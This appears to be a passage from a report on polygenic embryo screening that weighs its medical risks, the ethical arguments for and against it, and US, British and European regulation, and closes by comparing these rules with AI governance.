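Couples who have IVF only to screen their embryos take on all its risks. The woman may suffer bleeding, infection or ovarian hyperstimulation, a sometimes dangerous reaction to the fertility drugs, and she has a higher risk of pregnancy complications such as preeclampsia. Children conceived through IVF have higher rates of premature birth, low birth weight and birth defects. Polyakov and colleagues put the added risk to the child at around 1% and conclude that a child selected this way may end up less healthy than one conceived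 naturally. ACMG also warns that the risks may outweigh the benefits for these couples.

A rough comparison of the risks and benefits is inconclusive. An added risk of one percentage point is twice the reduction for schizophrenia and about eight times the 0.12-point reduction for type 1 diabetes. But the figures from Capalbo and colleagues imply a reduction of about 3.9 points for type 2 diabetes with five embryos, and a couple can screen for several diseases at once. Birth defects and type 2 diabetes are also hard to compare, because a birth defect is present from birth and type 2 diabetes usually develops in middle age. Infertility may explain part of the added risk, since many IVF children have infertile parents.

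A couple with a strong family history of a serious disease might reasonably accept these risks. The case is much weaker for a fertile couple who mainly want a few more IQ points for their child, since they would expose the child to medical risks for a non-medical gain. Infertile couples face a similar choice if they consider extra rounds of IVF just to have more embryos to rank.

### The case for selection

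Polyakov and colleagues subtitled their paper "not ready for prime time," but they don't object to selection as such and see nothing inherently unethical in wanting one's child to have the best possible life. One of them, the philosopher Julian Savulescu, is best known for arguing that parents should select their children. The group still concluded that clinics should not offer the test outside research, because the evidence was poor and companies played down its limits. So someone can believe that parents ought to pick the best embryo and still think today's test is too poor to sell. People who think it wrong to select for intelligence, however, would consider a more accurate IQ score worse.

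Savulescu set out his principle of procreative beneficence in 2001. It holds that couples who can choose among possible children should use what they know to pick the one whose life is likely to go best, or one whose prospects no other child's exceed. He applied this to intelligence as well as disease. The principle gives parents a moral reason that other reasons can outweigh, and Savulescu opposed forcing anyone to follow it. It also does not always favor the companies' product. If IVF would harm a child's prospects more than selection improved them, a fertile couple following the principle should conceive naturally.

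The philosopher Rebecca Bennett objected in 2009 that selection doesn't make any child better off. A different embryo would have become a different person, so parents who decline to select haven't wronged the child they have. In her view, parents may prefer the healthiest embryo but have no duty to select it. Savulescu's best answer is the case of a woman with rubella, an infection that can badly damage a fetus. Most people think she should recover before conceiving, even though waiting means having a different child. This answer works best for serious disease, because people disagree much more about whether a taller or cleverer child has a better life.

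Supporters of reproductive liberty make a more modest claim, that the decision belongs to the parents whether or not selection is wise. Cohn and colleagues quote Munday and Savulescu, who want no government interference and would leave couples equally free to refuse the technology. ASRM accepts that patients' choices deserve respect but says autonomy "alone is not a sufficient justification" for widespread use of an unsettled technology. Much of its concern is that patients may base their choices on misleading information. Better evidence and independent counseling would weaken that objection.

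In their 2014 paper *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by about 11.5 points. This is about twice Herasight's uncorrected estimate because they assumed a stronger predictor, which would have to explain half of the variance in IQ according to the formula used earlier. They argued that cognitive ability matters for national as well as individual success, but they expected selection in ordinary IVF to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over the next 50 years. Much larger changes would need eggs and sperm made from stem cells, which would let a laboratory carry out several generations of selection before anyone was born.

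The benefit to society would depend on how many people used screening, and few births involve IVF. It would also depend on how the extra ability was used. If a higher IQ mainly helps a child win a university place from someone else's child, nobody gains once everyone selects, whereas better medicines would benefit everyone.

Many people accept selecting embryos to avoid disease but not to choose other traits. Genomic Prediction's 2019 report calls avoiding disease "arguably a more ethical" use of the scores, and Harvard Medical School describes a survey in which far fewer Americans approved of predicting intelligence, height or skin color than of predicting disease. But the distinction between diseases and other traits is unclear. Cohn and colleagues cite interviews in which some doctors and patients brought up obesity when discussing physical traits, and learning disabilities when discussing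 intelligence.

### The case against selection

Disability critics object to what selection implies about people with disabilities. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch argued that earlier prenatal tests let a single characteristic stand for the whole of a future person. On this view, ranking embryos by their risk of schizophrenia suggests that the parents of people with schizophrenia should have chosen someone else. Defenders reply that reducing the risk of a disease needn't show disrespect for people who have it, just as a vaccination campaign doesn't insult people who are already ill. But vaccination protects an existing child, whereas selection replaces one possible child with another. Selection may also increase stigma whatever the parents intend, and ASRM fears that it could reduce research funding for the conditions involved.

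The philosopher Michael Sandel is more concerned with what selection does to parents. In *The Case Against Perfection*, he argued that children are gifts, that parents should be open to what they can't control, and that choosing a child's talents replaces this openness with a drive for mastery. Sandel accepted medical treatment, so his argument applies far more to IQ than to heart disease. The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that parents' bad attitudes don't make a beneficial act wrong. Parents also shape their children through schools and music lessons, and can love them unconditionally while doing so. Sandel saw pushy parenting as part of the same problem.

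Some of the pressure on parents comes from marketing. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) describes how Nucleus's New York advertisements, which included the slogan "Have a smarter baby," could leave parents feeling that they had already missed a chance. Once screening is on sale, parents who decline it may have to justify that decision to themselves.

Screening may also put pressure on the child. Parents who have paid $50,000 for an IQ ranking may expect a gifted child, although a below-average IQ remains quite possible. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) warns of false expectations and of parents treating children as objects. It suggests that policymakers consider a ban, perhaps with later exceptions for serious late-onset diseases. Counseling could lower expectations, and nobody has yet shown that selected children suffer in this way. But the risk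 exists even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as parents believe them.

Access to embryo screening is unequal because wealthy families can more easily afford it and the IVF it requires. The scores also work best for people of European ancestry, who already have better access to many kinds of care. Some bioethicists fear that repeated selection could eventually divide humanity into genetic haves and have-nots. One generation of selection wouldn't do that, because a selected child who has children with an unselected partner passes on only half of the genetic gain on average. The gap would last longer if selected people mostly had children with each other and their families kept selecting. Public funding could widen access, but Cohn and colleagues consider such funding unlikely while the benefit remains uncertain.

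Eugenics is the most common fear. In the survey that Cohn and colleagues cite, over 90% of respondents worried that screening would promote eugenic thinking or practices. In the early twentieth century, governments sterilized people they considered unfit, and scientists helped decide which mental conditions to eliminate. Defenders of embryo screening answer that today's parents choose freely and for their own child's sake. This difference is real, but many free choices can still create a social norm. If enough parents selected for lighter skin, for instance, they would reinforce racial prejudice without any government order.

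Savulescu's principle differs from the old eugenics in its means and also in its aim, which concerns the life of one child. Shulman and Bostrom come closer to the old aim, since they consider what a whole country might gain from more intelligent citizens, but they don't call for coercion.

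## The rules that apply, and the comparison with AI

In the United States, the medical societies' advice is voluntary. Neither ASRM nor ACMG can fine a member for ignoring it, and companies can sell scores directly to couples whose clinics prefer not to be involved. Several public bodies have legal powers over parts of the business, but no federal body checks before a sale whether a score predicts what the company claims.

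### Laboratory certification

Under CLIA, the main federal law for laboratories, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services certifies clinical laboratories or accepts accreditation from organizations it has approved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Rules FDA Lacks Authority to Regulate Laboratory Developed Tests* (2025), a laboratory needs qualified staff, calibrated equipment and quality controls, and has to demonstrate the proficiency of its tests several times a year. Its director must make sure the methods can produce results good enough for patient care.

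These rules should make laboratories less likely to misread an embryo's DNA. They don't require evidence that the weights in a score predict disease or that families end up better off, so a laboratory could pass every inspection even if its scores were worthless. The rules are also better suited to laboratories that handle samples than to companies that score a data file from another laboratory.

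### The FDA's failed rule

The FDA can require evidence that a medical device works before anyone sells it, and it treats the test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories as devices. For decades it claimed the same power over laboratory-developed tests but mostly chose not to use it. This allowed companies to start selling polygenic embryo screening without first showing the FDA that it works.

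The agency had tried to close the gap before. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025) describes draft guidance from 2006 and 2007 on tests with opaque results that a doctor couldn't work out independently. A polygenic score with secret weights fits that description, but the FDA never finished the guidance. It shelved a broader plan in 2016, and in 2022 Congress passed a larger law without including a bill that would have given the agency explicit authority. During the pandemic, the FDA let some laboratories that had notified it use their own COVID-19 tests before it authorized them. It later reported that some of these tests "proved to have performance problems or to be poorly validated."

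In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that counted laboratories as manufacturers of their tests. The duties would have taken effect in stages over about four years, starting in May 2025 with the reporting of harm and errors. Review before sale would have come last, between November 2027 and May 2028, so even if the rule had survived, no embryo score would have needed to pass it by now. The FDA also planned to exempt most tests already on sale in May 2024 from that review. The exemption would probably have covered Genomic Prediction's and Orchid's tests, but not Nucleus's embryo service or Herasight's, which came later.

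Laboratory groups sued, and on March 31, 2025 a federal court in Texas vacated the rule. The law defines a device with examples such as "instrument," "machine" and "implant." The court reasoned that these are all physical objects, whereas a laboratory test is a service, and that Congress had already dealt with laboratories through CLIA. The FDA didn't appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ruling removes most if not all laboratory-developed tests from the FDA's control. These tests remain under CLIA, which doesn't require laboratories to show that a test predicts anything.

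The ruling may not cover every embryo score. The court described laboratory tests as services that a laboratory performs on specimens at a physician's request. When Nucleus scores a file from Genomic Prediction, it has no specimen, and its customer is the couple. The FDA regulates some software as a medical device and could argue that Nucleus's scoring is software. But the court's reasoning about physical objects may also weaken the FDA's authority over software. The Congressional Research Service raises this question but doesn't answer it. An IQ or eye color score would be even harder for the FDA to regulate, because the legal definition of a diagnostic device refers to "disease or other conditions."

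### New York's permits

New York State comes closest to a review before sale. A laboratory that tests samples from New York needs a state permit, and the state reviews evidence for the laboratory's own tests, including whether they predict the condition in question. TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025) reported that Nucleus placed more than 1,000 subway advertisements in New York City while it could not offer its services in the state. The source is a podcast summary, so it is weak evidence of the company's legal position. A missing permit is a plausible reason Nucleus could not offer its services there. If so, the permit system stopped the sale but not the advertising, and couples could still go to a clinic in another state.

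### Advertising claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive claims about any product, including an IQ score. The nearest precedent is its 2023 case against CRI Genetics, which sold DNA tests for ancestry and health. The complaint accused CRI of claiming "accuracy greater than 99.9%" and falsifying reviews, and CRI paid $700,000 to settle with the FTC and California. The FTC cites the complaint in its guidance for genetic testing companies.

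An embryo screening company could face a similar case if it exaggerated its accuracy. But the FTC normally acts after the advertisements have run, and a company that described a weak score honestly could keep selling it. It has also become harder for the FTC to recover money. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away its usual way of getting refunds through the courts. In 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a false advertising order the agency had issued through its in-house process, according to *The Ad Standard* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simpson Thacher. The FTC has proposed new rules that would let it seek money from violators, but they concern housing fees and subscriptions.

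In September 2026 the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's own watchdog, found that Nucleus's marketing overstated the accuracy of its predictions for disease risk, height, IQ and eye color. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reported that Nucleus would appeal. Appeals go to a second industry panel, the National Advertising Review Board.

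NAD can only recommend changes, but if an advertiser refuses, it can refer the matter to the FTC. It referred Ava, a fertility company whose "guarantee" could be mistaken for a promise of pregnancy, because Ava hadn't agreed to comply, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's advertising law article *What Exactly is Guaranteed*. The decision on Nucleus supports the critics who think the company exaggerates, but it concerns only the wording of advertisements. In December 2026, CBS News still listed intelligence among the traits Nucleus offers to predict.

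### Why lawsuits have had little effect

Customer lawsuits so far concern PGT-A, the test that counts chromosomes, though TBPN Digest mentions a competitor's suit against Nucleus. Truth in Advertising's *Petersen et al. v. Natera, Inc* lists a pending California case from 2024 that accuses the laboratory company Natera of falsely advertising its test as 99% accurate. In March 2026 customers filed *Anderson et al. v. Genomic Prediction Inc. et al* (2026), which challenges how the first seller of polygenic embryo screening marketed its chromosome test.

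Two other cases show how hard it is for customers to prove that they were harmed. In Delaware, a federal judge dismissed a complaint by customers who said they wouldn't have bought the test if they had known its failure rates. The judge ruled that they hadn't shown an injury but left them free to try again, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Putative Class Over Alleged Faulty Genetic Testing For Embryos* (2025). In Colorado, a clinic chain won because none of the patients claimed that their own test was wrong or had deprived them of a pregnancy, according to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*.

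Buyers of a polygenic score would find it even harder to show that their own result was wrong. If a child given a 9% risk of diabetes develops it, that doesn't disprove the prediction, and the diagnosis may come long after the deadline for suing. A claim that false advertising led buyers to overpay is more promising, because it depends on the price and the company's statements, not on the child's health. The law firm Migliaccio & Rathod says on its page *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation* that it is looking into both companies' accuracy claims. The page is marketing for the firm, and an investigation doesn't mean that a lawsuit has been filed.

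### Britain's list of permitted tests

In Britain, by contrast, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act prohibits embryo testing except for listed purposes, and clinics need a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). A clinic may test for a serious condition only if there is a particular risk of it, usually because a parent or relative is a known carrier. The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that polygenic screening fits none of the listed purposes, and the HFEA's board confirmed this in September 2025. Parliament last revised the testing rules in 2008, years before anyone sold a polygenic embryo score, but the Act still bans the new test because it prohibits testing for any purpose it doesn't list.

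British clinics may offer PGT-A, and recent versions of the test often sequence the embryo's DNA. The weak point in the rules is that some couples have obtained this raw data under data protection law and sent it to American companies. Cristina Hickman, founder of the London clinic Avenues, describes two such patients in BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*. Before a transfer, clinics routinely ask patients whether they prefer a particular embryo, and patients needn't give a reason.

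Hickman wrote to the HFEA about the problem in 2025. Thompson first responded publicly in BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*, saying that couples may seek testing overseas but a British clinic shouldn't use the results to decide which embryo to transfer. He now also says that patients have no automatic right to the raw data, and that a clinician who acts on a preference based on polygenic results would be breaking the law and face regulatory action.

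British data protection law defines personal data by whether it relates to an identifiable living person, not by what that person may do with it, and an embryo's genome contains a good deal of information about both parents. Thompson's claim that information isn't the patient's personal data if it can't lawfully guide treatment is therefore open to challenge. BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK*, a reply to Thompson, notes that neither the courts nor the data protection regulator has settled the question. Hickman argues that a laboratory would break the law by refusing such a request.

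The HFEA has clearer authority over the transfer itself, because it licenses the clinic. One license condition forbids transferring an embryo if it, or material taken from it, has undergone an unauthorized genetic test. If scoring a data file counts as such a test, a strict reading, which the HFEA has not adopted, would bar the transfer of every embryo the couple had scored, whatever its rank.

Enforcement is still difficult, since the clinic may not know why a couple prefers a particular embryo. The European Institute of Bioethics reports that clinics generally accept the couple's choice unless there is a medical risk. Hickman concludes that the ban can't be enforced and leaves patients without proper counseling. She wants Britain to legalize health scores, with mandatory counseling, but not selection for intelligence or looks. Her clinic would presumably gain patients from this change,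 though her point about counseling doesn't depend on that.

The ban still has some effect, because no British clinic can sell the test and couples have to find an American company and obtain the data themselves. The HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* calls for modern legislation, but Parliament decides whether to permit polygenic screening.

Germany and France are stricter. Germany's Embryo Protection Act makes genetic testing of embryos a crime unless there is a high risk of serious hereditary disease or the test is meant to detect severe damage likely to end in miscarriage or stillbirth. An ethics commission must approve each case. French law limits testing to couples who are very likely to have a child with a particularly serious, incurable genetic disease, and it doesn't allow routine PGT-A. Most French couples therefore have no data file to send abroad for polygenic scoring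 and would need to have IVF in another country.

### Could UK Biobank refuse?

Heliospect, the start-up that sold IQ rankings privately, used data from UK Biobank. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the company had mentioned predicting complex traits in its application, but not embryos or IQ. UK Biobank nevertheless said the use appeared consistent with its access conditions.

Those conditions are contractual. Researchers have to apply for the data, describe a health-related project in the public interest and sign an agreement, so UK Biobank could forbid embryo selection or trait selection in future agreements. It couldn't easily recall what researchers have already published. Anyone can download the results of many genome-wide association studies and build a score from them, and other countries have large collections of their own.

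A refusal would do more to hinder companies' efforts to improve and check their scores, which require data on individuals. Herasight's main within-family test of its IQ score used data from siblings in the UK Biobank. Without such data, a company might sell a less accurate score and have less evidence of how well it works.

### Comparing the rules with those for AI

Writers on AI policy have drawn on both British embryo law and the FDA. In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, formerly of Google DeepMind, presents Britain's Warnock committee as an example of how to govern a new technology. In 1984 the committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, recommended a licensing body and a 14-day limit on embryo research, and Parliament enacted both in 1990. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines the FDA, which can keep a product off the market until the company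 supplies evidence. Applying either example to polygenic screening is an inference, as is the rest of this comparison.

Companies in both industries do much of the testing of their own products. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Embryo screening companies have no comparable federal framework, even a voluntary one.

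Neither embryo-screening companies nor AI companies are bound by expert warnings, but the US government has restrained AI companies in other ways. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Export controls are based on national security, which would be hard to use as a reason to stop companies from ranking embryos by predicted IQ.

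Slow timetables are a problem for regulating both embryo screening and AI. The Texas court struck down the FDA's rule before its first stage took effect. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Both services cross borders easily, but a British couple using a foreign screening service must return to a licensed clinic for the embryo transfer, while someone using a foreign AI model may never need a licensed intermediary. Controlling inputs looks more promising for AI than for embryo screening, because advanced chips are physical goods from a few manufacturers. The United States has restricted their export since 2022. Anyone can copy the published genetic weights used in screening, just as they can copy the downloadable weights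 of an AI model.

Embryo screening has had hundreds of customers, while more than a billion people use AI. AI also changes faster. Polygenic scores improve as researchers collect more data, with diminishing returns for parents, but AI models can change substantially within months, so a four-year phase-in would leave many generations of models unregulated.

Embryo screening and AI also differ in whom they can harm. Embryo screening mainly affects the couple and a child who had no say, although wide use could affect others through stigma or inequality. AI can harm people who have never used it by helping an attacker break into their computers. Those victims didn't buy the product or rely on its advertising, so the consumer protection rules that apply to Nucleus would do little for them.
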